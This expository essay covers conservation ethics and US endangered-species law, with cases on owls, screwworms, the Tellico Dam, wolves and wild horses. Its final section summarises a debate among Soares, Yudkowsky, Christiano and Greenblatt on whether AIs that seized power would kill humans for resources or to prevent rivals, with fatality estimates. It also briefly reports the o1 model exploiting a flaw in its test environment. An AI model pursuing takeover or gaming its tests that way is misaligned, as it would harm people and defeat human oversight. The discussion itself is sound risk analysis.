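The choice between two owl species in the Pacific Northwest is harder, because protecting one means killing the other indefinitely. Northern spotted owls live in old forests, and their numbers have fallen by more than half since the mid-1990s in most of the areas that biologists monitor. Logging began the decline, but the main threat now is the barred owl, a larger and more adaptable relative that takes over spotted owls' territories. Barred owls spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century, probably helped by the trees that settlers planted or allowed to grow on the plains.

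David Wiens and colleagues tested whether shooting barred owls would help spotted owls. In five study areas, they removed 2,485 barred owls from some patches of forest and left other patches alone. Spotted owls kept declining by about 12% a year where barred owls remained, but by only 0.2% a year where hunters removed them. This is much better evidence than there is for most predator control, because the researchers followed both kinds of forest before and after the shooting.

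On that basis, the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan in 2024 that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California, or 15,000 a year. The agency says the annual number is less than 0.5% of the continent's barred owls. More owls would keep arriving from the east, so the plan is to keep controlling their numbers, with no prospect of eradication. Shooters will kill far fewer than the plan allows unless somebody pays them, and in 2025 officials cancelled more than $1 million in grants for related work in California.

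Animal welfare groups object to shooting the owls and have sued to stop the plan. They estimate that it would cost $1.35 billion, based on $3,000 an owl in one early grant and the full 450,000 owls. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan. The timber industry had lobbied to keep it, because some federal logging in western Oregon relies on it to offset harm to spotted owls. Many conservationists also supported the plan.

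The two owls look so alike that shooters need training to tell them apart, and they sometimes interbreed, so the choice between them can hardly rest on which is more appealing. Supporters of the plan choose the spotted owl because it is rare and was there first. Opponents answer that a barred owl suffers no less for being common, and that a subspecies cannot suffer at all. Some biologists, who practice *compassionate conservation*, hold that conservationists should avoid deliberate killing even to save a species. Their critics reply that refusing to kill also harms individual animals. On Santa Cruz, eagles would have gone on killing individual foxes. This reply is persuasive when a single campaign ends the problem, but less so for the owls, because the killing must continue for decades and the spotted owl may still die out.

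### Creatures almost nobody defends

Hardly anyone objects to the campaign to exterminate the Guinea worm. People swallow its larvae in dirty water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg. Sufferers often cool the burning in a pond, where the worm releases new larvae. No drug or vaccine exists, so health workers teach people to filter their water and stay out of it while a worm is emerging, and pay rewards for reported cases. There were an estimated 3.5 million human cases in 1986. *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026), from the Carter Center, the charity that leads the campaign, reports ten in 2025.

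The same worm infects dogs and other animals. Six African countries reported 683 infected animals in 2025, a slight rise due to increases in Cameroon and Angola. The campaign must clear these infections too, and if it does, the species will be extinct. The Carter Center accurately describes this as eradicating a disease, but that description makes it easy to overlook that the worm causing the disease is an animal.

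The New World screwworm, a flesh-eating fly that breeders fight by releasing sterile males, has recently become a much more urgent problem. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, traces its return. The United States was considered free of the fly from 1966, and with its partners later pushed it back through Mexico and Central America. In 2023 it broke out again in Panama and Costa Rica. By October 2026 Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases. The first American case was a three-week-old calf in Texas on 3 June 2026, according to USDA APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*. By 6 November there were 116 American cases, more than half of them from the previous 30 days. Experts told Inyama (2026), in *The New World screwworm has returned to the U.S. Now what?*, that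 clearing the country again could take over a year.

A group of ethicists, biologists and social scientists had already asked whether people should eradicate the screwworm fly everywhere. Their paper, *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), concludes that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only very rarely. Most of the group thought the screwworm qualified. It sometimes attacks people as well as animals, and the wounds are hard to treat and can kill slowly. Its disappearance from North and Central America did no known ecological damage. The recent outbreaks suggest that eradication from one region may not last.

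Genetically modifying the fly could make its worldwide extinction affordable. Sterilising flies with radiation is probably too expensive for most of South America, where the fly remains common. Scientists have bred a strain whose females die unless they are fed an antibiotic. By withholding the antibiotic, breeders can raise only males, which need less radiation and so stay healthier and mate more. If breeders released these males without sterilising them, their daughters would die and their sons would pass the trait on for a few generations. A gene drive would spread the trait further.

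Kaebnick and colleagues reached different conclusions about two other cases. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, so the case for wiping out the mosquitoes that carry it is arguably stronger than the case for wiping out the screwworm. But people can eliminate malaria without wiping out the mosquitoes, by eradicating the parasite that causes it with bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps modified mosquitoes. Rats and mice threaten many island birds with extinction, and a gene drive would be a kinder way to remove them than poison, but the group would reject one that carried more than a negligible risk of wiping out a rodent species worldwide.

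One objection is that every species, the screwworm as much as the panda, has value in itself, whatever it does to others. The group treats such value as real but limited, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether a species has any value merely by being one. The screwworm is an easy case for someone who denies this value, but someone who accepts it needs to explain why suffering outweighs it here and not when a lion eats a zebra alive. The best answer is probably that other animals depend on lions, while nobody has found any that depend on screwworms. But the group concedes that biologists have not studied the fly's ecological role well. It may help to keep deer numbers down.

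Another worry is that people reach this conclusion out of disgust. Western conservationists often say that all species have equal value in themselves, but they do not act as if they believe it. Vets who bred the last California condors in captivity rid them of lice, and a louse that lived only on condors apparently died out. Kaebnick and colleagues admit that dislike of parasites may influence their own judgement, and compare it to the medieval "great chain of being", which ranked creatures from low to high. The harm is real and would justify action against a more appealing insect, so disgust does not make the conclusion wrong. But it is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, because few people will defend the fly.

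People may also cite one extinction as a precedent for others. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, a follow-up from the bioethics institute that helped to organise the group, says economic interest alone would not justify an extinction. That limit could be hard to keep. When the screwworm reached Texas, a senior agriculture official called protecting the livestock industry a matter of national security, and ranchers' losses will probably motivate any campaign more than the suffering of wild deer will. Kaebnick, the institute's director of research, recommends deciding each case narrowly, as a careful court would, so that approval for the screwworm would not count as approval for the next pest.

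Kaebnick and colleagues would give local people most of the say over removing an invasive animal from their own area. They are less sure that local people should have most of the say over a complete extinction, because people all over the world claim a stake in whether a species exists and have long helped to protect animals in other countries. But most of the remaining screwworms are in South America, where Uruguay has taken the first steps towards a campaign against them. Ranchers there could fairly point out that the United States got rid of its own screwworms without asking the rest of the world for permission.

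## How law binds the stronger party

For most of American history, a wild animal belonged to nobody until somebody killed or caught it. English judges had borrowed this rule from Roman law, and a New York court applied it in 1805 in *Pierson v. Post*. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with hounds when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. The court let Pierson keep it because chasing an animal does not make you its owner. One judge would have given the fox to Post, but only to encourage people to hunt such a "noxious beast".

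States later limited hunting, and in 1896 the Supreme Court accepted that a state could regulate game on behalf of its people. The same power let states pay bounties on wolves, so an animal's fate still depended on what the current majority wanted. Laws passed in the 1970s changed this by letting private citizens sue to hold the government to rules it had made earlier, even after it had come to regret them.

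### The Endangered Species Act

Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 with almost no opposition. The House approved the final text by 355 votes to 4. Many members probably had bald eagles and grizzly bears in mind, but the Act covers any animal or plant species except insect pests that pose an overwhelming risk to people.

Protection starts when the government lists a species. A species is *endangered* if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and *threatened* if it is likely to become endangered. Anyone can petition for a listing. The Fish and Wildlife Service decides on land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service on most marine ones.

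US law forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, even on private land. Taking includes shooting, trapping, harassing and harming, according to *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group. For decades, regulations defined harm to include destroying habitat in a way that kills or injures wildlife, so a landowner could break the law by felling the trees where an owl nested. Timber interests challenged this definition, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1995.

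Section 7 of the Act gives federal agencies a further duty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains. Before an agency builds, funds or licenses anything that may affect a listed species, it must consult one of the two wildlife services. If the project may harm the species, the service writes an opinion on whether it is likely to jeopardise the species. If jeopardy is likely, the service must look for an alternative that avoids it. Any citizen can sue to enforce these rules, which matters because the government often breaks them.

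Bittel reports that only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed under the Endangered Species Act since 1973 have gone extinct. This is weaker evidence for the Act than it seems, because many listed species would probably have lasted fifty years without it, and most are still on the list because they have not recovered.

### A small fish and a nearly finished dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. Farmers, anglers and Cherokee people opposed it because the reservoir would flood farmland, a trout river and the sites of old Cherokee towns. In August 1973 the biologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a perch about three inches long, living on gravel that the reservoir would cover. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later.

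Hiram Hill, a law student at the University of Tennessee, and his professor Zygmunt Plater saw that they might be able to use the fish to stop the dam. They petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service to list it, which the agency did in 1975, and then sued TVA. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably wipe out the darter, but refused to halt a project that was about 80% complete. An appeals court reversed this decision in 1977 and ordered TVA to stop.

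The Supreme Court upheld the order in June 1978 by six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger first concluded that finishing the dam would break the law. Section 7 required agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise a listed species, and made no exception for projects already under way. TVA argued that "actions" meant only new projects. Burger replied that closing the dam's gates was an action TVA had yet to take. Earlier bills had asked agencies to protect species only where practicable, but Congress had removed that qualification.

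TVA also pointed out that Congress had kept funding the dam after learning of the fish, and that committees had written in their reports on the funding that the Act should not stop the project. Burger answered that funding a project does not implicitly repeal a law that forbids it, and that a committee's opinion is not an act of Congress.

Chief Justice Burger then considered whether the Court had to stop the Tellico Dam, on which the government had spent more than $100 million. Judges usually weigh the harm an order would do against the good. Burger held that Congress had already weighed them, because it meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost". In his dissent, Justice Lewis Powell called the result absurd and expected Congress to change the law.

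Congress did so within five months. It created the Endangered Species Committee, which could exempt a project from section 7. The committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", was made up mainly of senior federal officials. To grant an exemption, it must normally find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a region or the nation.

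In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist, observed that the dam was not worth finishing even though it was 95% complete. The remaining costs, including the farmland it would flood, exceeded the expected benefits, although the dam's supporters had presented the case as a valuable project against a worthless fish.

Tennessee's members of Congress then attached an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill. The House accepted it in under a minute, without anyone reading it aloud, and the Senate agreed by 48 to 44. TVA closed the gates that November. The darter survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found more elsewhere, and the government took it off the list in 2022. In 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues concluded from the darter's genes and anatomy that it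 had never been a separate species. The Act also covers subspecies and distinct populations, so the listing might have been valid anyway.

### The exemption committee in 2026

The committee granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years. In 1979 it exempted a dam in Wyoming whose builders agreed to protect water for whooping cranes. In 1992 it exempted logging in the spotted owl's forests in Oregon, but the government withdrew that exemption after a lawsuit.

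On 31 March 2026 the committee met again and exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes and the vote was unanimous, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026). Officials had found that drilling was likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. The most recent estimate, from 2022, was that 51 remained.

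The committee relied on a previously unused clause that requires it to grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds one necessary for national security. Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, reports that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the country was at war with Iran. The ordinary route would have been difficult because the drilling had a workable alternative, as oil companies were already following measures meant to keep ships from hitting whales. Congress had set up the committee to weigh a project's benefits against a species, but this clause lets one official decide.

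The practical effect is still uncertain. Three weeks later, federal fisheries officials said that other drilling regulations still protected the Gulf's endangered species (Stevenson, 2026, *What 'God Squad' exemption?*). Several groups have sued to overturn the exemption.

### Changing the rules and keeping the Act

Officials can also weaken the Act by changing the regulations that interpret it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program keeps a timeline of these changes. On 10 July 2026 the government withdrew the definition of harm that covered damage to habitat. Later that month it ended automatic protection for newly listed threatened species, so each now needs its own rule. It also gave economic costs more weight in deciding which habitat to protect. In September the head of the Fish and Wildlife Service told staff that "take" means only an act directed at a particular animal.

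Under that reading, a developer who fills in a pond to build houses has not taken the fish in it, even if they were the last of their kind. The ban would no longer cover habitat clearing, a leading cause of extinction. Federal agencies would still have to consult before funding or licensing such a project. Supporters, including the Washington Examiner's *Commonsense Endangered Species Act reform* (2026), say the July rules restore the law that Congress passed.

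Courts will have to decide whether that is true. When the Supreme Court upheld the old definition of harm in 1995, judges usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what Congress meant by the word. Environmental groups and 21 state attorneys general have sued over the new rules. The changes may not last. NPR's *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026) notes that President Biden reversed changes from Trump's first term, and in March 2026 a judge struck down four regulations from 2019.

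### How wolves came back

The federal government once paid hunters to clear wolves from the West, but after it listed wolves as endangered in the 1970s, the law required it to help them recover. Ranchers near Yellowstone objected to any release. Congress had offered a compromise in 1982 by allowing "experimental" populations with looser rules, which around Yellowstone let ranchers shoot wolves caught attacking livestock. In 1995 and 1996, biologists released 31 Canadian wolves in the park and 35 in central Idaho.

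Farm groups sued, and in 1997 a federal judge ordered the government to remove the wolves. He reasoned that the looser rules unlawfully reduced protection for any wolves that had walked in from Canada on their own. Ranchers had nearly got rid of the wolves with a law meant to protect them. The wolves stayed during the appeal, and a higher court reversed the order in 2000.

By the end of 2010 the northern Rockies had about 1,650 wolves, far more than the original goal of 300. The Fish and Wildlife Service had twice tried to take them off the endangered species list, but judges blocked both attempts. In 2011 Congress settled the matter as it had settled Tellico, with a clause in a budget bill. The clause removed wolves from the list in Montana, Idaho and parts of other states, and barred courts from reviewing the decision. The states have allowed hunting ever since (Mott 2026, *The future of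 wolf protections in the West hangs on the Ninth*).

In January 2021 the first Trump administration ended protection for wolves in most of the remaining states. The next month, hunters and trappers in Wisconsin killed 218 wolves in less than three days, although the state had set their quota at 119. A judge restored protection in 2022. Wolves are now listed as endangered in most of the lower 48 states and as threatened in Minnesota. Montana, Idaho and Wyoming manage their own wolves. The seven western states with wolves had about 2,800 at the end of 2022.

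Every part of this arrangement is in dispute. In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service refused to restore protection to western wolves because it said they formed one connected population that was not in enough danger to qualify. A judge called the refusal "arbitrary and capricious" in 2025. On 13 October 2026 an appeals court heard arguments about both that ruling and the 2022 one, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *9th Circuit to Hear Wolf Protections Arguments* (2026), a statement from one of the groups that sued.

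Politicians are trying to end the dispute faster. In August one Democratic senator, Cory Booker, blocked a bill to remove the wolf's federal protection (Stevenson, 2026, *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf*). In September President Trump ordered the interior secretary to decide within 90 days, by early December, whether wolves still qualify for protection and, if they don't, to start removing it (Corbin, 2026, *Trump gives feds 90 days to consider removing endangered species protections*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as help for ranchers. The decision was still pending on 20 November (George-Griffin, 2026, *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*).

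### Wild horses on the range and in holding

Mustangs descend from horses that escaped from settlers, and for decades people rounded them up for pet food. After schoolchildren across the country wrote letters of protest, Congress unanimously passed the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act of 1971, which banned private citizens from capturing or killing the animals on most federal land. New Mexico tested the ban by rounding up and selling 19 burros, or donkeys, but the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1976.

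The Act did not settle how much land the horses should have. The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after most of them, must share the range among horses, wildlife and privately owned livestock. It sets a maximum for each herd, and the maximums total 25,592 animals. In March 2026 there were 85,466 on its land, half of them in Nevada, according to the bureau's *Program Data*. Another 58,025 lived in government corrals and pastures in May.

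Herds can grow by 19% a year, which doubles them in about four years. The bureau removed about 63,000 animals between 2021 and 2025, but *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured*, by Return to Freedom, a group that campaigns for the horses, reports that the population is almost exactly the same as it was five years ago. Capturing the 14,378 animals in the title would do little more than hold the total steady, because the herds gained about that many last year.

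The bureau spent $153 million on the programme in the 2024 fiscal year, including $101 million on holding animals that had already left the range. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2025) puts the cost of keeping one animal for life at about $27,500, compared with $1,500 to place it with a private owner. The most common contraceptive vaccine costs about $2,500 per mare, including capture, and usually works for only a year. The bureau gave just 921 fertility treatments in 2025.

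Reducing the herds to the maximum of 25,592 would mean removing nearly 60,000 animals. Caring for all the removed animals for life would cost about $1.6 billion, and existing facilities have room for only 21,000 more. Holding the herds at that size would be much easier, because they would produce fewer than 5,000 surplus animals a year, and private owners and other agencies took about 8,000 in 2025. The bureau is stuck because nobody will pay the one-off cost of reducing the herds, and the public will not accept killing the animals, which is the cheapest method.

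The 1971 Act, as later amended, requires the bureau to kill healthy surplus animals that nobody will adopt. The bureau has not done so since 1982, and for most of that time Congress has forbidden it through a clause in yearly spending laws. This popular protection therefore depends on Congress renewing the clause every year. Trump's proposed budget for 2020 would have dropped the clause, but Congress kept it. His proposed budget for 2027 would also drop it and cut the programme's funding, according to Humane World for Animals' *President Trump’s proposed budget abandons wild horses to slaughter*. The bureau is reviewing non-lethal methods.

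Some horses already end up at slaughterhouses. A 2004 law lets the bureau sell older horses and those that adopters have repeatedly passed over. Once sold, they lose their protection. The bureau says it does not sell to slaughterhouses or their suppliers, but The New York Times' *Under Trump, protected wild horses are going to slaughter* (2026) reports that cheap sales have made it possible for horses to end up there. The number sold rose from 1,509 in 2024 to 3,718 in 2025. Buyers may want horses for many reasons, so the increase alone does not show how many were slaughtered.

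### Who may sue for an animal

The lawsuit that stopped the navy from shooting goats on San Clemente Island conflicted with the navy's duty to protect other species under the Endangered Species Act. The goats were destroying the habitat of plants and birds found only on the island, several of them endangered. Give Our Animals Time won a delay for the goats, but another group, the Animal Lovers Volunteer Association, lost in 1985. The appeals court held that shooting the goats did the group's members no personal injury, because the island was a military base they could not visit. The navy removed the last goats in 1991, and in 2023 the government declared that four of the island's plants and a sparrow had recovered.

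The association lost because American courts require *standing*: whoever sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. Someone who watches wolves in Yellowstone can usually show such an injury if the wolves are in danger. In 1992 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about American-funded projects that might harm elephants, leopards and crocodiles abroad. Two women from the group that sued had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The danger to the animals counted only if it would injure one of the women.

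Lawyers have tried naming animals as plaintiffs. In 2004 a US appeals court rejected a suit against navy sonar brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The judges thought Congress could allow animals to sue, but found that it had not. In 2021 a US court accepted Colombia's hippos as "interested persons", but the ruling only let their lawyers question two experts in Ohio, and Colombian officials could ignore it.

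These laws are commitments that people have made to one another, not to the animals, and they work by changing which side needs a political majority. Without the Endangered Species Act, opponents of the Tellico Dam would have needed a majority in Congress to stop it. With the Act, a student and his professor needed only to persuade a court, and the dam's supporters had to find the majority. A law can thus protect an animal for a while after the people in power have changed their minds. The snail darter gained almost three years, long enough for biologists to establish it in another river, and the wolves of the northern Rockies had time to multiply.

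Enforcement still depends on people who care enough about an animal to pay for lawyers, which favours wolves over mussels. If they lost interest, the ban on harming a species could stay in force with nobody to invoke it against the government. Congress can also withdraw protection, as it did for Tellico in 1979 and for wolves in 2011. Lawmakers have been reluctant to do this openly, and both times they used a spending bill and left the rest of the Act alone. The Act's funding authorisation expired in 1992, and Congress has never renewed it but has funded the work every year since.

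## The dispute over whether an AI would spare humans

Suppose AI systems have taken over and nobody can stop them. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect such systems to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks the chance that billions of people would die is closer to 50% than to 99%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also expects about half of all people to die on average. All four think a takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about how likely the AIs are to have some reason to keep people alive, and about how much a weak reason would help.

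### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that gives no weight to humans or any other sentient life. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and living things contain energy. Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to work faster and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. It would also have a use for the Sun's output, and if it surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

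People often object that an AI could mine asteroids instead of taking the biosphere. Soares answers that it could do both, and that the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than collecting it uses. He also argues that an AI would have a separate motive to kill people, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would probably be easier than guarding them or making everything safe against whatever they build next.

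Soares does not think the survival of cows should reassure anyone. People keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and cow numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. Horses outlasted their usefulness only because some people like them. An AI would also let humans live if it liked having them around more than whatever it could make out of them, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

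Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what Earth's sunlight would cost an AI that had enclosed the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of light with a radius *r* of about 6,400 km. At Earth's distance *d*, 150 million km, the Sun's light is spread over a whole sphere, so Earth's share is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

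Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. If Arnault gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. Another reader pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. That matters if the AI has any respect for what belongs to others, but Yudkowsky's example is about an AI with no interest in humans. He says the example is meant only to refute the idea that the size of the solar system makes people safe, and it does refute that idea.

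An AI might also seek only a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop after building one like that. He expects that if an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. He also argues that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer.

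### The price of sparing people

Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product, and keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by closer to a month than a year. There are 12 billion months in a billion years, so an AI planning to spread through space over that long would lose very little from a one-month delay.

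The energy in living things matters even less. By Soares's figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere could be worth more to an AI that had not yet left Earth, but only for a short time.

Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight falls within Christiano's range, so the two sides roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Keeping only the people alive would take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take more energy, but the total would still be tiny.

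Christiano argues that sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even very weak preferences would decide what happens to people. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI cared about humans to the same slight degree, it would give up the resources needed to keep them alive. If it slightly preferred them dead, that preference would matter more than the resources it could gain by killing them.

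Christiano therefore thinks other causes of death are more likely, and considers conflict between AIs the most probable. A delay of a few days would matter little to AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose a war against the others. A weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover because it could not control them otherwise, or carry out threats to make them back down. Finally, an AI might have goals that conflict with human survival. It could want Earth in particular for a data centre, or it could have a high discount rate, like the whale owner in Clark's model who gains by killing the whole stock at once.

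Soares disagrees about conflict because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make any fight over resources short. Several AIs could also reach an agreement that excludes people. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argues that an AI could keep humans from building a rival by guarding them, since several superintelligent guards for each person would not take many more resources than feeding that person. This is a good answer for an AI that already has factories and robots everywhere, but it does not help people during the takeover, when the AI has few guards to spare.

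### Caring a little, and caring in the right way

Christiano thinks AIs are fairly likely to care slightly about humans because humans, the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, care slightly about weaker creatures. He estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on those creatures' wishes. Evolution did not aim for this, whereas AIs learn from human writing and their developers reward them for behaving kindly, so he sees no reason to be confident that AIs will care a million times less. Yudkowsky replies that human kindness has particular causes that AI training may not reproduce, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place.

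Whether an AI would spare humans may depend on what kind of AI takes over. Christiano's argument fits systems that resemble today's language models. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that future AI will work differently and, without a conceptual breakthrough, will be callously indifferent even to its own programmers. If that is right, kind behaviour in current models is weak evidence of how the systems that could take over would behave.

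Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies, and sparing Earth would delay it enough to lose one. If the value it places on galaxies is proportional to their number, it will spare Earth only if it values humanity more than a whole galaxy, which requires more than slight caring. If instead it values every doubling of its territory equally, so that *G* galaxies are worth ln *G*, losing one reduces that value by about 10⁻⁹, and it will spare Earth if humanity's survival is worth more to it than that.

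Greenblatt avoids this difficulty by applying the term only to a motive strong enough to make an AI devote a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much that comes to. He says that even people who strictly weigh pros and cons would be unlikely to kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy. That seems true of most people, but it is weak evidence about how AIs would act.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI could care about people and still do terrible things to them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare such an AI to human conservationists. People want to preserve nature, but they have other wishes too, and if they had the power, many would remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, or at least make the process painless. An AI's wish to preserve humans would similarly be mixed with its other preferences,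 so it would probably alter the humans it kept.

An AI that wanted to give people what they want could go wrong just as easily. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with three examples, which they don't offer as predictions. The AI might grant every request without safeguards, including a request to end the world. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish an AI that has all of humanity's values at a low weight, which might treat people well using a small share of its resources, from one that has only some of those values at any weight. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might give people the same best day over and over.

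Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound stranger than it is. He argues that if people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and it hated their plan, most would try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people object to being killed or rewired. Soares answers that the harm could come in steps, with people agreeing to each change and ending up as something they would have rejected at the start. He concedes that an AI with arbitrary goals might keep the people who already exist and warp them instead of killing them.

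Christiano has the stronger argument when the harm is obvious and people can refuse it. His reply is weaker when change is gradual, because an AI could respect every refusal and still choose what to offer people.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would carry a 25% chance of human extinction and kill about 50% of people on average. He considers three causes of death, and describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

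| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover apply to cases in which industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

The estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month, or they might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. They might also never get around to it, just as human organisations usually neglect very small, inexpensive priorities unrelated to their main work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough.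 He raises this to about 75% because some AIs would care much more and others would not want to expand quickly, which leaves the 25% in the table.

Multiplying the chances of escaping extinction from each cause (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) gives about 0.78. That implies a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects 35% of people to die, which adds another 26% on average and brings the expected share of people who die to 51%.

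The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least slightly about people. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that AIs with full power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone. One reader of his notes put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%. If 15% replaces 85% and the other figures stay the same, the chance of extinction rises from about 22% to at least 86%. Even if AIs were certain to care slightly and this were always enough motive to spare people, the takeover alone would still kill a quarter of people on average.

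Greenblatt's 85% rests more on the possibility that somebody would reward the AI for keeping people alive than on kindness. Aliens that the AI met later might do so because they value living humans. More exotically, civilisations that had kept control of their own AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that spare people. A real AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people too. This is a form of *acausal trade*, in which two parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

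In later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough to spare humans at about 35%, and the chance that acausal trade with outsiders would be enough at 75%, provided the AIs take such trade seriously. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one held would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%. But he accepts that they are correlated, and some AIs may ignore such trade, so his later figures imply less than 85%. He has also become somewhat more pessimistic, and now puts the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35%. The reader who doubted him thinks few aliens would want these particular humans to live, since an AI could offer the aliens a trillion other happy beings instead.

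Soares was not persuaded either. He said the idea that AIs would make backups of people and sell them to aliens was narrow and specific. Nobody has evidence about what aliens want or whether any exist within reach, so the part of the estimate that depends on them is little more than a guess.

### Replies from 2026

A critic who admires much of Greenblatt's work argued in 2026 that an AI takeover would kill either few people or nearly everyone. In the critic's view, people would resist an AI that was boiling the oceans, and either they would stop it early or it would exterminate them to end their resistance. Defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids tend to keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise suddenly. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

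The passengers on an airliner all suffer the same crash, whereas people are spread over a planet. Some disasters kill only part of a population, as the Black Death did when it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Unlike a plague, an AI that considered people a threat might search for survivors, so the critic's argument is stronger for deliberate extermination than for deaths from pollution or war between AIs.

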